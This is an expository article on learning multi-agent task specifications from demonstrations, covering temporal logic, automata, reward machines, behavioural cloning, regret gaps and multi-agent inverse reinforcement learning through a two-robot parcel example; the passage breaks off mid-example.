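# Demonstration or specification: inferring formal task specifications from multi-agent demonstrations

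## What does it mean to show a task or to specify it?

A task specification states exactly which behaviours count as doing a task. People who build robots and software agents need one, or some stand-in for one, before a machine can do a job for them. For a group of agents, the task includes how they coordinate, such as who goes first, who waits and who keeps out of whose way. The designer can show the task by recording the agents doing it well and having a learning program copy the recordings. Or she can specify it in a formal language and leave a planning program, or a learner that improves by trial and error, to work out the behaviour. In a third approach, which combines the two, a program infers the specification from the recordings, and the designer can then read it, correct it and combine it with others.

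Roboticists study copying under the names learning from demonstration and imitation learning. Guiding a robot through a job is often easier than programming the job. Writing a specification belongs to program verification, the branch of computer science that checks whether software can go wrong. Its best-known language for order in time, linear temporal logic (LTL), goes back to Amir Pnueli's work of 1977. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) gives LTL's original purpose as the specification of concurrent programs, which run side by side and compete for shared resources, much as two robots compete for a corridor. The third way, inferring a specification from demonstrations, has a forerunner in software engineering. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) introduced a tool that recorded how working programs used a network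 interface and condensed the records into a small state machine (create a socket, bind it, listen, accept connections, close). They built it because programmers had been reluctant to write specifications. A programmer could review the inferred machine before a verification tool used it to find bugs.

### Two robots, a door and a parcel

The definitions in this section use one small example. Robots A and B start in a depot. A corridor leads from the depot to a hall, which has a plate in the floor and a locked door to a store containing a parcel. The door unlocks when A stands on the plate, and it stays unlocked afterwards. B must then collect the parcel, which it picks up on entering the store. B is strong enough to force the locked door, but the designer does not want it to. She also does not want both robots in the corridor at the same time, because they tend to collide there.

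Tasks of this kind are common test cases. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with three agents. The first agent presses a yellow button so that the second can reach a green one. The green button lets the third agent join the second on a red button, which needs two agents at once. The first agent can reach the goal only after they press it. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) reuses a buttons task and adds a cramped kitchen corridor where an agent that has finished its part must get out of the other's way.

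The standard model for such settings is the Markov game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a set of players, a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each player. A discount rate, which makes later reward worth less, is optional. Here the players are robots A and B, and there are six places, so a state is one of 36 pairs of positions. Both robots act at once, each moving to a neighbouring place or waiting. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the pair of actions. In the cooperative version that Neary and colleagues use, all players share one reward.

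A joint trace records the states and actions of all the agents at each moment of one episode. The table shows three joint traces, listing only positions because the moves show the actions.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, A | depot | corridor | hall | plate | plate | plate | plate | plate |
| Run 1, B | depot | depot | corridor | hall | doorway | store | store | store |
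| Run 2, A | depot | depot | corridor | hall | plate | hall | hall | hall |
| Run 2, B | depot | corridor | hall | hall | hall | hall | doorway | store |
| Run 3, A | depot | depot | corridor | hall | hall | hall | hall | hall |
| Run 3, B | depot | corridor | hall | hall | hall | hall | doorway | store |

Runs 1 and 2 are good demonstrations. Run 3 is a failure that differs from run 2 in a single cell. At moment 4, A stays in the hall and never touches the plate, so B forces the door.

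### The task as formulas

From here on, a specification means the set of traces that count as success. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, write it as φ ⊆ (S × A)^τ, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and τ a fixed length. They had a single teacher in mind, but the definition also works for a team if S is the set of joint states and A the set of joint actions. Runs 1 and 2 are in the set and run 3 is outside it. Membership is yes or no, so run 1 does not rank above run 2 for reaching the parcel two moments sooner. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that an aim such as "run as fast as possible" does not fit this form, though they think a yes-or-no task like "win the race" will often lead to the same behavior.

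A formula describes the traces compactly, without listing them one by one. It is built from atomic propositions, basic statements that are each true or false at a given moment. The example needs five: `press_A` (A is on the plate), `through_B` (B is in the doorway), `parcel_B` (B is in the store and has the parcel), `corridor_A` and `corridor_B`. A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. This is trivial in a simulation but not with real sensors. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that errors in detecting events lead a learner to the wrong task description.

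The designer's requirements are then three formulas, all of which must hold:

- `(not through_B) until press_A`
- `eventually parcel_B`
- `always not (corridor_A and corridor_B)`

These are formulas of LTL on finite traces, the variant for tasks that end. De Giacomo and Vardi define "p until q" to mean that q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before it. "Eventually q" is short for "true until q", and "always p" means that p holds at every moment of the trace. In run 1, A first presses at moment 3, and B is not in the doorway at moments 0, 1 or 2, so the door rule holds. It also holds in run 2, where A presses at moment 4. Run 3 fails the rule because A never presses, although it satisfies the other two formulas.

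The exact definition settles cases that the English leaves open. B may be in the doorway at the moment A first presses, because the rule restricts only earlier moments. The rule also requires A to press, so a run in which both robots sit in the depot breaks it, even though neither has touched the door. A designer who only wants to forbid forcing the door can use the release operator, which *DeepDFA* (2026) defines from until by negation. If A never presses, `press_A release (not through_B)` still holds, provided that B never goes through. This formula is stricter than the original rule in one respect, since it also keeps B out of the doorway at the moment A first presses.

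The formula `always eventually press_A` also changes meaning on finite traces. In the original logic, where traces are endless, it means that A returns to the plate again and again. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it means only that A is on the plate at the last moment. Run 1 satisfies it, because A happens to end on the plate, and run 2 does not.

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false propositions with measured quantities and puts time intervals on the operators. The corridor rule might become "always, between 0 and 60 seconds, the distance between A and B is above 1 metre". STL can also measure by how much a formula holds or fails. If the closest the robots get is 1.4 metres, the formula holds by 0.4 metres, and if it is 0.7 metres, the formula fails by 0.3 metres.

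### The task as an automaton

The same specification can be written as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) with four states. A DFA is a machine with finitely many states that reads which propositions are true at each moment, changes state accordingly, and accepts or rejects when the trace ends.

| State | Goes on to | Goes to "failed" if |
|---|---|---|
| locked (start) | open, when A presses | both robots are in the corridor, or B is in the doorway and A is not pressing |
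| open | done, when B has the parcel | both robots are in the corridor |
| done (accepting) | – | both robots are in the corridor |
| failed | – | – |

In all other cases the state does not change. In run 2, the automaton stays in "locked" until moment 4, then in "open" until moment 7, when it reaches "done". In run 3, it is still in "locked" when B enters the doorway at moment 6, so it moves to "failed" and stays there.

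The table follows mechanically from the formulas. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) states the theorem that every formula of LTL on finite traces can be translated, in time double-exponential in its size, into a DFA that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. That running time hardly matters for three short formulas, but it can for long ones. In *Multi-Property Synthesis*, Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) combine requirements by running one automaton for each in parallel and treating the combination of their states as a single state. The door rule needs three states, the parcel rule two and the corridor rule two, which makes twelve combinations. In eight of them a rule has already been broken beyond repair, and these merge into "failed". One of the remaining four, with the parcel in hand, the plate untouched and the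 door unforced, cannot occur in this building.

Automata are more expressive than formulas of LTL on finite traces. For example, a DFA can check that a trace has an even number of moments, which De Giacomo and Vardi show no such formula can do. They suspect that people still prefer formulas because automata seem too procedural and low-level to be an attractive way to state what one wants.

### Why the door rule needs memory

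Most reinforcement learning starts from a reward function that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Such a function suits the corridor rule, since a penalty for both robots being in the corridor doesn't depend on the past. It doesn't suit the door rule, because success there depends on earlier steps. At moment 5 of runs 2 and 3, the robots are in identical positions, and they do the same things from then on, yet one run succeeds and the other fails.

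No choice of rewards earlier in the run can make up for this. Suppose that some reward on the present step added up to 1 over every successful run and 0 over every failed one. Let *a* be what run 2 has earned by moment 5, and *b* what run 3 has earned. Now allow the runs one more moment and consider two continuations. In one, B goes straight through, which earns a further *c*. In the other, A steps onto the plate and B goes through afterwards, which earns *d*. These amounts are the same after either history, because the reward cannot depend on what came before. Three of the four combinations are successes, so *a* + *c* = 1, *a* + *d* = 1 and *b* + *d* = 1. The second and third equations give *a* = *b*, so *b* + *c* = 1 as well. But *b* + *c* is the total for run 3, which should be 0. Discounting doesn't help, since all four runs reach moment 5 at the same time.

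A designer might compromise and give reward only when B goes through the door while A is on the plate. Robots that pursue this reward will obey the door rule, but they will also treat run 2 as worthless even though it is acceptable, so the reward describes a narrower task than the one she had in mind. This difficulty is general. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers tasks given as a set of acceptable policies (rules that pick actions from states), an ordering of policies or an ordering of traces. It attributes the cases that rewards cannot express to the same restriction, that reward can depend only on the present step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) cautions that this earlier result supplies only a counterexample for each kind of task, and that it took other work to find conditions under which a reward does exist.

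The obvious repair is to add memory to the state. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) discusses a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. The designer writes the reward as a temporal formula about the past, and an algorithm labels each state with only the history the formula needs. For the door, one bit is enough to record whether A has pressed yet. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), such an addition is always possible outside pathological cases.

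Choosing which bit to add requires knowing the door rule. Without that rule, a learner that has only the recordings would have to allow for every bit of history that might matter. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that storing the whole history makes the number of states grow exponentially.

Reward machines combine memory and reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one as a finite automaton that changes state as high-level events occur and outputs rewards as it does so. For the parcel task, it can have the same four states as the DFA, with a reward of 1 on the move from "open" to "done", where the episode ends, and 0 on every other move. This reward depends on history if the situation includes only the robots' positions, but it becomes an ordinary reward once the situation also includes the machine's state. An ordinary reward function is a machine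 with one state. Like all finite automata, reward machines cannot keep an unbounded count, so they cannot express a reward that depends on one, such as how many times a robot has visited a place.

### Three routes to the same behaviour

If the designer has a program imitate runs 1 and 2, the program fits a policy to the recorded pairs of situation and action but produces no written statement of the task. In run 2, both robots are in the hall at moments 3 and 5. A steps onto the plate at moment 3, but at moment 5 A waits and B goes through the door. A copying program whose only input is the robots' positions therefore gets contradictory examples of what to do in the same state.

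If instead she writes the three formulas, she needs no recordings, but the agents still have to learn how to satisfy them. Hammond and colleagues built a learning algorithm for this case. It takes a team of agents in an unknown environment and one or more LTL formulas, and searches for the joint policy (one policy per agent) that maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying the formulas. If she writes "until" when she means "release", the algorithm will optimise for a different task from the one she intended.

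The third route infers formulas from the recordings. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues start with a model of how the environment responds to actions, a collection of demonstrations, and a concept class, which is the set of candidate specifications the learner considers. The answer is the candidate that is most probable given the demonstrations, though calculating that probability is a separate problem. Their formulation assumes one teacher, so it covers A and B only if we treat them as a single teacher taking joint actions. This is reasonable when A and B share a goal and can see the same things, but much less so otherwise.

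Some such ranking is unavoidable because many specifications fit the recordings. Runs 1 and 2 satisfy the designer's three formulas, but they also satisfy `eventually parcel_B` alone, the specification that allows everything, and the one that allows only these two runs. Ammons and colleagues trace the problem to E. Mark Gold's theorem that a learner given only correct examples cannot be sure of ever settling on the right automaton, since any finite list of examples from an infinite set could also have come from a finite set.

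Failed demonstrations help in inferring a specification. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) infers rules from successful and failed traces together. In one example, a single agent must cross a grid with three holes in it. From two successes and two failures, the program correctly inferred that the agent must eventually reach the goal, but it also inferred that the agent must never move upwards, a spurious rule that happened to fit the traces. A controller built on those rules led the agent into a hole. After that failure and one more, the program inferred the correct rule, which is to stay out of all three holes. A person can read a spurious rule like this and delete it, whereas the same mistake would be much harder to find inside a copied policy.

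### Demonstrating together and demonstrating alone

"Multi-agent demonstration" here means a joint trace that agents produce by acting together in one environment. It is easily confused with a collection of traces from demonstrators who each work alone. If ten people each steer one robot through a kitchen, they produce ten records of one task, and the interesting differences are in the demonstrators' skill and taste. When agents A and B act together, they produce one record with a column for each agent, and much of the task depends on how their actions line up.

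The table shows how much depends on that. Put A's column from run 1 next to B's column from run 2. Each robot now does exactly what it did in a successful run, and at moment 1 they are both in the corridor. Combine the columns the other way round and they meet there at moment 2. So a designer who recorded A alone and B alone, with somebody propping the door open, could learn both routes perfectly and have no evidence about the corridor rule or the door rule. The statistics differ too. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that demonstrations are independent draws, which is reasonable for one whole run and the next but false for two columns of the same run. (A data set can of course be both kinds at once, if many teams each record joint traces.)

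A lone demonstrator does well by choosing the best available policy, but when two agents act together, the best policy for A also depends on what B does. Game theory handles this with equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. (Hammond and colleagues use a stricter version for Markov games, in which this must hold from every state.) Runs 1 and 2 could both come from equilibria in which the parcel gets collected. But even though the robots have the same goal, it is also a Nash equilibrium for both to stay in the depot for ever and never collect the parcel. A gains nothing by going to the plate if B never comes, and B cannot succeed if A never presses it.

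In a correlated equilibrium, agents can coordinate through a shared signal. Suppose the robots have separate errands in the hall and each prefers to use the corridor first. Going first is worth 2, going second is worth 1, and both get 0 if they enter together or both wait. "A first" and "B first" are Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each robot enters at random with probability 2/3, so they collide in four cases out of nine and earn 2/3 each on average. Now suppose a traffic light picks one robot by a fair coin flip and signals it to go and the other to wait. Neither gains by disobeying, since the robot told to go would get 0 by waiting and the robot told to wait would get 0 by going. A distribution over joint recommendations with this property is a correlated equilibrium. This one earns each robot 1.5 on average with no collisions, and no pair of independent strategies can reproduce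 it. Anyone who studied A's recordings alone would see a robot that enters first about half the time, apparently at random. They would need the joint traces to see that it never enters together with B.

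## What does a team learn by copying demonstrations?

The simplest way to copy is behavioural cloning, which treats each recorded moment as an example of what to do in that situation. If there are few enough states to list, cloning only requires counting. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) defines a clone that takes action a in state s with probability N(s, a) / N(s), where N(s) is how often s occurs in the recordings and N(s, a) is how often the expert took a there. In a state that never occurs, the clone chooses uniformly at random. For larger problems, engineers train a neural network on the same pairs of state and action. Cloning needs only the recordings, so the learner doesn't need a reward function or have to try anything out in the environment.

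Runs 1 and 2 of the parcel task pass through 11 of the 36 joint positions. Suppose the designer clones each robot separately. Both robots start in the depot. A left first in run 1 and waited in run 2, and B did the opposite, so each clone leaves with probability 1/2 whatever the other does. Both leave with probability 1/4, and both stay with probability 1/4. If both stay, they choose again, so they eventually enter the corridor together in one third of runs. They are then in a joint position that neither recording contains, and they move at random.

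She can avoid this by cloning the pair as a single agent whose actions are pairs of moves. The joint clone is trained only on "A leaves, B waits" and "A waits, B leaves", so it never sends both. But it still breaks the door rule, because run 2 gives contradictory examples for the hall. When both robots are there, a clone given only their positions sends A to the plate half the time and B to the door half the time. Half of its runs start like run 2, so B forces the door in a quarter of all runs. More recordings of the same kind would only make these fractions more exact. The theory in the rest of this section avoids the problem by assuming that experts' choices depend only on the present state and perhaps the time, so the state must already record whether A has pressed the plate.

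Joint cloning also gets harder as teams grow. With four moves per robot, three robots have 64 joint actions and ten have over a million.

### Practising against the recordings

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, show that the loss from joint cloning can grow with the square of the episode's length. Let H be the number of steps and ε the clone's average error in the states that the experts visit. The first mistake can come at any of the H steps, and it may take the team to a state the demonstrations don't cover, where it can keep losing reward for the rest of the episode. The total loss can therefore be of order εH². With an error of 1% and 100 steps, this is 100, which is the most reward a whole episode can give if the reward per step is at most 1.

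Adversarial imitation reduces the loss by letting the learners practise. Jiaming Song and colleagues extended it to teams in 2018 with multi-agent GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). In a simple joint version described by Tang and colleagues, one program searches for a reward function that scores the experts' runs far above the learners' runs to date. A reinforcement learner then trains a new joint policy to do well under that reward. These two steps repeat many times, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation. If no reward function can separate the learners from the experts, both have the same occupancy measure, which is how often each combination of state and joint action occurs.

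Because the learners have seen where their own mistakes lead, the loss is only of order εH, where ε is now the mismatch that remains per step. In the example above that would be 1 instead of 100. In return, the learners need access to the environment or a simulator, and a fresh round of reinforcement learning for every new reward function. (These reward functions serve only to tell the two sets of runs apart. Finding out what the experts actually wanted is a different problem.)

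### When an agent stops obeying

Up to now every agent has done what the learned policy told it to. Robots A and B will do so, because the designer controls both. Drivers who use a navigation app may not, and this is the case that Tang and colleagues have in mind. Their learner is a mediator, a joint policy σ that looks at the state and privately recommends an action to each agent. Write σ_E for the experts' policy and J_i(σ) for the total reward that agent i can expect if everyone obeys σ. The value gap is then

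max_i [ J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ],

or how much worse off the copy leaves the agent that loses most by it.

A deviation φ_i is a rule by which agent i replaces some recommended actions with others, depending on the state and on what the mediator recommended. J_i(σ, φ_i) is what agent i can expect if it uses φ_i while the others obey. The regret of a policy is the most that any agent can gain in this way:

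R(σ) = max_i max_φi [ J_i(σ, φ_i) − J_i(σ) ].

The regret gap is the learners' regret minus the experts' regret, R(σ) − R(σ_E). A policy whose regret is at most δ is a δ-approximate correlated equilibrium. If the experts' regret is at most δ₁ and the regret gap is at most δ₂, the learners' regret is at most δ₁ + δ₂, so a small regret gap approximately preserves the experts' equilibrium.

For a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equal. Deviating means using another policy, so regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy's value, and that value cancels out when we subtract one regret from the other. With several agents, the gaps can differ. Tang and colleagues prove that learners can match the experts' occupancy measure exactly, which makes the value gap zero under every reward function, and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to H. A zero regret gap implies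 a zero value gap if it holds for every possible reward function and deviation. Holding under the true reward alone is not enough, because a game can have a good equilibrium and a bad one, both with zero regret.

### The counterexample with ten steps

The proof uses a small game in which two agents share every reward and each can play a₁, a₂ or a₃. They start in s₀ and then follow one of two tracks, the odd states s₁, s₃, …, s₁₇ or the even states s₂, s₄, …, s₁₈. The eight odd states from s₃ to s₁₇ each give a reward of 1, and all other states give 0.

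In s₀ both experts play a₁, which puts them on the even track, where they earn 0. If agent 1 plays a₂ instead, the team goes to s₁. From there the pair (a₂, a₁) leads to s₃ and the states that give a reward. But in s₁ both experts would play a₃, and as long as agent 2 does so, no action by agent 1 can get the team to s₃, so agent 1 gains nothing by deviating.

The learners match the experts in every state except s₁, where both learners play a₁. The demonstrations could not have corrected this, because the experts never reach s₁. If agent 1 instead plays a₂ in both s₀ and s₁, agent 2 follows its learned policy and plays a₁, and the team receives a reward of 1 in each of the last eight steps.

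| Total reward | Everyone obeys | Agent 1 plays a₂ whenever told to play a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' policy | 0 | 0 |
| Learners' policy | 0 | 8 |

The value gap is 0 − 0 = 0. The experts' regret is 0 and the learners' is 8, so the regret gap is 8. With H steps the regret gap is H − 2, so with 100 steps it would be 98.

I find it hard to call this a disaster, given that both agents end up 8 better off when one of them disobeys.

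The experts' equilibrium is itself poor, and the copy is worse only because it is less stable. If the agents share a reward, their designer would welcome the deviation. The result matters more when one agent gains at another's expense.

### Filling in the unvisited states

Tang and colleagues offer two algorithms that keep the regret gap small. Both require mistakes to be recoverable, meaning that a single wrong move never changes an agent's expected return under the experts' policy by more than a constant u.

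The first, MALICE, also needs coverage, meaning that the experts visit every state with probability at least β. Under that assumption, plain joint cloning has a regret gap of order εuH/β at most. But β can be tiny, and with 36 states it is at most 1/36. MALICE reduces the bound to εuH by giving more weight to recorded states that the learners would visit more often under some deviation than the experts did, and by training against the worst deviation.

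Covering every joint position conflicts with demonstrating the task well. In the parcel task, one of the 36 joint positions has both robots in the corridor, so the experts would sometimes have to break the rule they are supposed to teach.

The second algorithm, BLADES, does not require coverage, but it needs experts who can answer questions. In each round it runs the learners under every possible deviation, asks the experts what they would recommend in the resulting states, and retrains on all the answers so far. Its bound is also εuH.

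Neither algorithm is practical as it stands, because both loop over all deviations. Freihaut and colleagues point out that the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. Even if each robot had only two actions, the 36 states of the parcel task would allow 2⁷² deviations per robot, or about 5 × 10²¹. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

The designer's formulas also cover situations that neither recording shows. For example, if B is on the plate while A is still in the depot, the door rule still requires A to press before B goes through. The formulas determine which continuations count as success, though they don't specify which moves the robots should make.

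### How many recordings does it take?

Freihaut and colleagues study two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They judge a pair of policies by its Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best response. The gap is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. With N recordings of an equilibrium, their bound on the clones' Nash gap is proportional to C/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many recordings if C stays the same.

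The coefficient C measures how far an opponent can move play away from the states in the demonstrations. It is based on how often one player's best response to the other's clone would reach each state when played against the real expert, divided by how often the two experts reach that state together. C is the largest such ratio for one player plus the largest for the other. If a best response leads to even one state that the experts never reach, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

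In general, no better method of learning from the recordings can avoid this. Freihaut and colleagues construct a game with infinite C in which every learner that has only recordings, however many, ends up with an expected Nash gap of at least 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. At γ = 0.99 that is 100. Knowing how the game's states connect doesn't help, because each pair of actions at the critical point leads to a different state, and the connections don't show what the experts would have done. That knowledge would have helped in the ten-step game, where the learner could have recommended a₃ to both agents in s₁ and so returned to states it had examples for.

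Their remedy is again to query the experts, but with a manageable amount of computation. One algorithm, MAIL-BRO, relies on an oracle that supplies the best response to any policy, and needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries to bring the Nash gap down to ε. The other, MURMAIL, needs no oracle. It can't compute a best response without access to the rewards, so it trains an opponent to steer play towards states where the learner and the expert disagree most, then queries the expert there and adjusts the learner. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁸ queries, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256. That is too many queries for a human expert to answer, so the expert would have to be a program.

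Freihaut and colleagues tested MURMAIL on the game from their impossibility proof. Cloning failed when C was infinite, while MURMAIL kept reducing the Nash gap. When C was finite, cloning could be more efficient than MURMAIL. Because the game was built to defeat cloning, these results give little indication of how often cloning fails on real tasks.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) examines when a designer who can't question anybody can infer from a small copying error that the team is close to an equilibrium. If the experts visit every state and the learners match their occupancy measure exactly, the learners have recovered the experts' policy and therefore the equilibrium. Matching only how often each state occurs is not enough, even if the experts visit every state. In the paper's example, the experts and the learners both spend a third of their time in each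 of three states, but the experts earn 2/3 per step on average while the learners lose 1 per step, because the reward depends on the actions. This failure also shows up in the value gap, so the example is a warning about recordings that leave out the actions.

Bergerault and colleagues find a favourable case, in which each expert plays a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. The Nash gap is then at most of order nε/(1 − γ)² for n agents with cloning error ε. But tasks that need coordination tend not to have dominant strategies. For example, whether B should enter the corridor depends on whether A is about to.

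An unvisited state is also less of a problem if it resembles a visited one. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for linear Markov games, in which each player's rewards and transition probabilities, averaged over what the other experts do, are linear in d known features of the state and the player's action. The paper redefines C to compare features instead of individual states. The new C is never larger than the old one and can be finite when the old one is infinite. Cloning then needs on the order of H⁵C²d/ε² recordings, leaving out logarithms and a constant for the scale of the game, so doubling the length of the episodes multiplies the requirement by 32.

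The choice of features is a compromise, because giving all states the same features would lower the coefficient to its minimum, 1, but leave the learner unable to tell the plate from the store. Viano and colleagues also give an interactive algorithm for designers who can query the experts. The amount of data it needs depends on d instead of the number of states. They report that a neural-network version clearly beat cloning at Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

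### Who drives the robots?

All these results assume that somebody can supply joint demonstrations. In *R2BC*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) object that one person can rarely steer several robots at once. They tried it with three robots, using three of the sticks on two game controllers. The demonstrator often attended to only one or two robots, or laid the controllers on a flat surface and worked the sticks with both hands.

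Recording each robot alone would be easier but would lose the coordination. Round-Robin Behavior Cloning (R2BC) is a compromise. The person controls one robot for an episode while the others act on what they have learned so far, then switches to the next robot. At regular intervals, each robot retrains on the moves the person made for it, using only what that robot could observe.

Mattson and colleagues compared R2BC with joint cloning on four simulated tasks for two or three robots, with a trained program as the demonstrator. R2BC did as well or better on all four, even though joint cloning learned from near-perfect joint demonstrations. They attribute this to R2BC's clumsy teammates, which make the demonstrator show how to dodge a robot that strays or rescue a push that goes wrong. Near-perfect demonstrations contain few such moments. When the teammates stood still or moved at random throughout,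 the results became unreliable.

R2BC covers some of the states that good joint demonstrations miss, but these are the states that incompetent teammates happen to produce, and a self-interested agent might look for other states. Mattson and colleagues measured the team's reward, not what an agent could gain by deviating.

The researchers also tested both methods on three small physical robots, after giving 240 human demonstrations in simulation for each method and task. R2BC earned 5.9 times as much reward as joint cloning at pushing a block (p = 0.0126). It earned 3.25 times as much in navigation, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.0773). The navigation difference became significant once a supervisor could take over a stuck robot for three seconds. The tests used only five starting positions, and the researchers gave the demonstrations themselves. The methods also differed in more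 than how the demonstrations were given, since R2BC gives each robot its own policy and joint cloning used one policy for all three. In simulation, separate policies alone significantly improved joint cloning on the pushing task, so they may explain part of R2BC's advantage there.

A team trained by copying is still limited by its demonstrator. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) uses R2BC as a starting point for trial and error. At each step, every robot has two candidate actions, one from its copied policy and one from a new policy that is still learning. Critics, which are networks that predict future reward, score all the combinations (eight for three robots), and the team mostly acts on the better ones. Training pulls each new policy towards the copied action only where the critics score that action higher. After training, each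 robot runs its new policy alone.

The table gives final scores with simulated demonstrators. Higher is better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | R2BC copy | Demonstrator | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: three robots reach separate goals | −48.7 | −17.9 | −20.9 |
| Buzz Wire: two robots guide a ball down a corridor | −137.5 | −71.2 | −68.9 |
| Balance: three robots lift a package on a beam | 0.287 | 0.372 | 0.423 |
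| Transport: three robots push a heavy package | 15.7 | 37.2 | 21.3 |

The method did better than the copied policy in every task and better than the demonstrator in two. Three other learning methods, two of which used the same demonstrations, made almost no progress on Balance and Transport.

But it needs a known team reward. In Balance, the reward is 1 when the package reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, a success condition that somebody wrote down. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations then only make the task learnable and don't have to specify it.

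In a further test on Buzz Wire, one of the researchers gave 24 demonstrations by hand, and only 13 reached the goal. Cloning used all 24 in the same way because it does not distinguish failed episodes from successful ones. The copied team scored −143.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to −87.7 using a reward that depends on the ball getting close to the goal. The copied policies contain no such condition, so a designer who had only those policies could not tell the 13 successes from the 11 failures.

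## Why not recover reward functions instead?

A designer who wants to tell good episodes from bad ones could use a score instead of a yes-or-no condition. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best available in a given environment. Ng and Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if every reward is zero, all behaviour is equally good, so any demonstration fits. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that experts are more likely to produce a trace the more reward it earns. In an environment without chance, a trace that earns 1 more unit of reward is e (about 2.7) times as likely. The method then picks the reward function that makes the recorded traces most probable. The designer can use that function to train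 new policies in a changed environment, which she cannot do with a copied policy.

### From one expert to several

When several agents act, the best behaviour for each depends on the others, so IRL needs some notion of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium assumes that nobody ever makes a mistake, which makes it a poor fit here. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) uses an equilibrium that allows for mistakes. In its model, the agents take turns reconsidering their actions, and each picks an action with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the reward the action would earn given the others' current choices. If λ is 0, the agent picks at random, and as λ grows it almost always picks the best action. The equilibrium is the set of joint-action frequencies that this process converges to.

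MA-AIRL, the method of Yu and colleagues, trains a classifier for each agent to separate the expert's steps from the learner's, as multi-agent GAIL does. In GAIL, the classifier gives every step a probability of 1/2 once the learner matches the expert perfectly, so it can't be used to recover a reward. MA-AIRL builds the classifier as exp(f) / (exp(f) + q), where q is the probability that the learner's policy gives to the action and f is a learned score. When this expression equals 1/2, f equals log q, so f still distinguishes likely actions from unlikely ones.

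The score f can still differ from the true reward through reward shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the parcel task, this could be a bonus for entering the hall and a penalty for leaving it. Along a run, the bonuses and penalties cancel, so the best policies stay the same. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2011 that shaping also preserves the Nash equilibria of a game. MA-AIRL trains a separate network for Φ to absorb such additions.

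Yu and colleagues tested the method with 200 simulated expert episodes per task. In a navigation task for three agents, the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.88 with the true rewards, compared with 0.56 for the scores from multi-agent GAIL. In a competitive task, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.45. They could calculate these correlations only because the tasks were simulations with known rewards.

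A newer method, MAMQL, avoids the adversarial training. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) train a critic for each agent that predicts the return from each of that agent's actions, averaged over the other agents' likely actions. Each agent then effectively faces a single-agent problem, for which an IRL method already existed. They compared the methods on a two-agent gem-collecting game, a two-agent cooking game and a four-car road intersection. The table gives average returns.

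| Method | Gems, per agent | Cooking | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Older single-agent method, given joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Cloning each agent separately | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MA-AIRL did much worse here than in its creators' tests, where it nearly matched the experts. Haynam and colleagues also note that all their experts were programs, and that people may have biases that the method's model of behaviour doesn't capture.

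MAMQL recovers rewards in a separate step, which searches for a reward function whose average over the other agents' likely actions matches the critic. If two robots have four moves each, each robot's reward function has sixteen values in every state, one for each pair of moves, but the matching imposes only four conditions on them. Many reward functions meet these conditions, and the training procedure returns one of them.

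### One choice of crate, many reward functions

A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. Two robots each choose to lift a heavy crate or a light one, and either crate needs both robots. Each robot gets a reward of 3 if they move the heavy crate, 1 if they move the light one, and 0 if they choose differently. The designer doesn't know these rewards, but she sees the robots choose the heavy crate every time.

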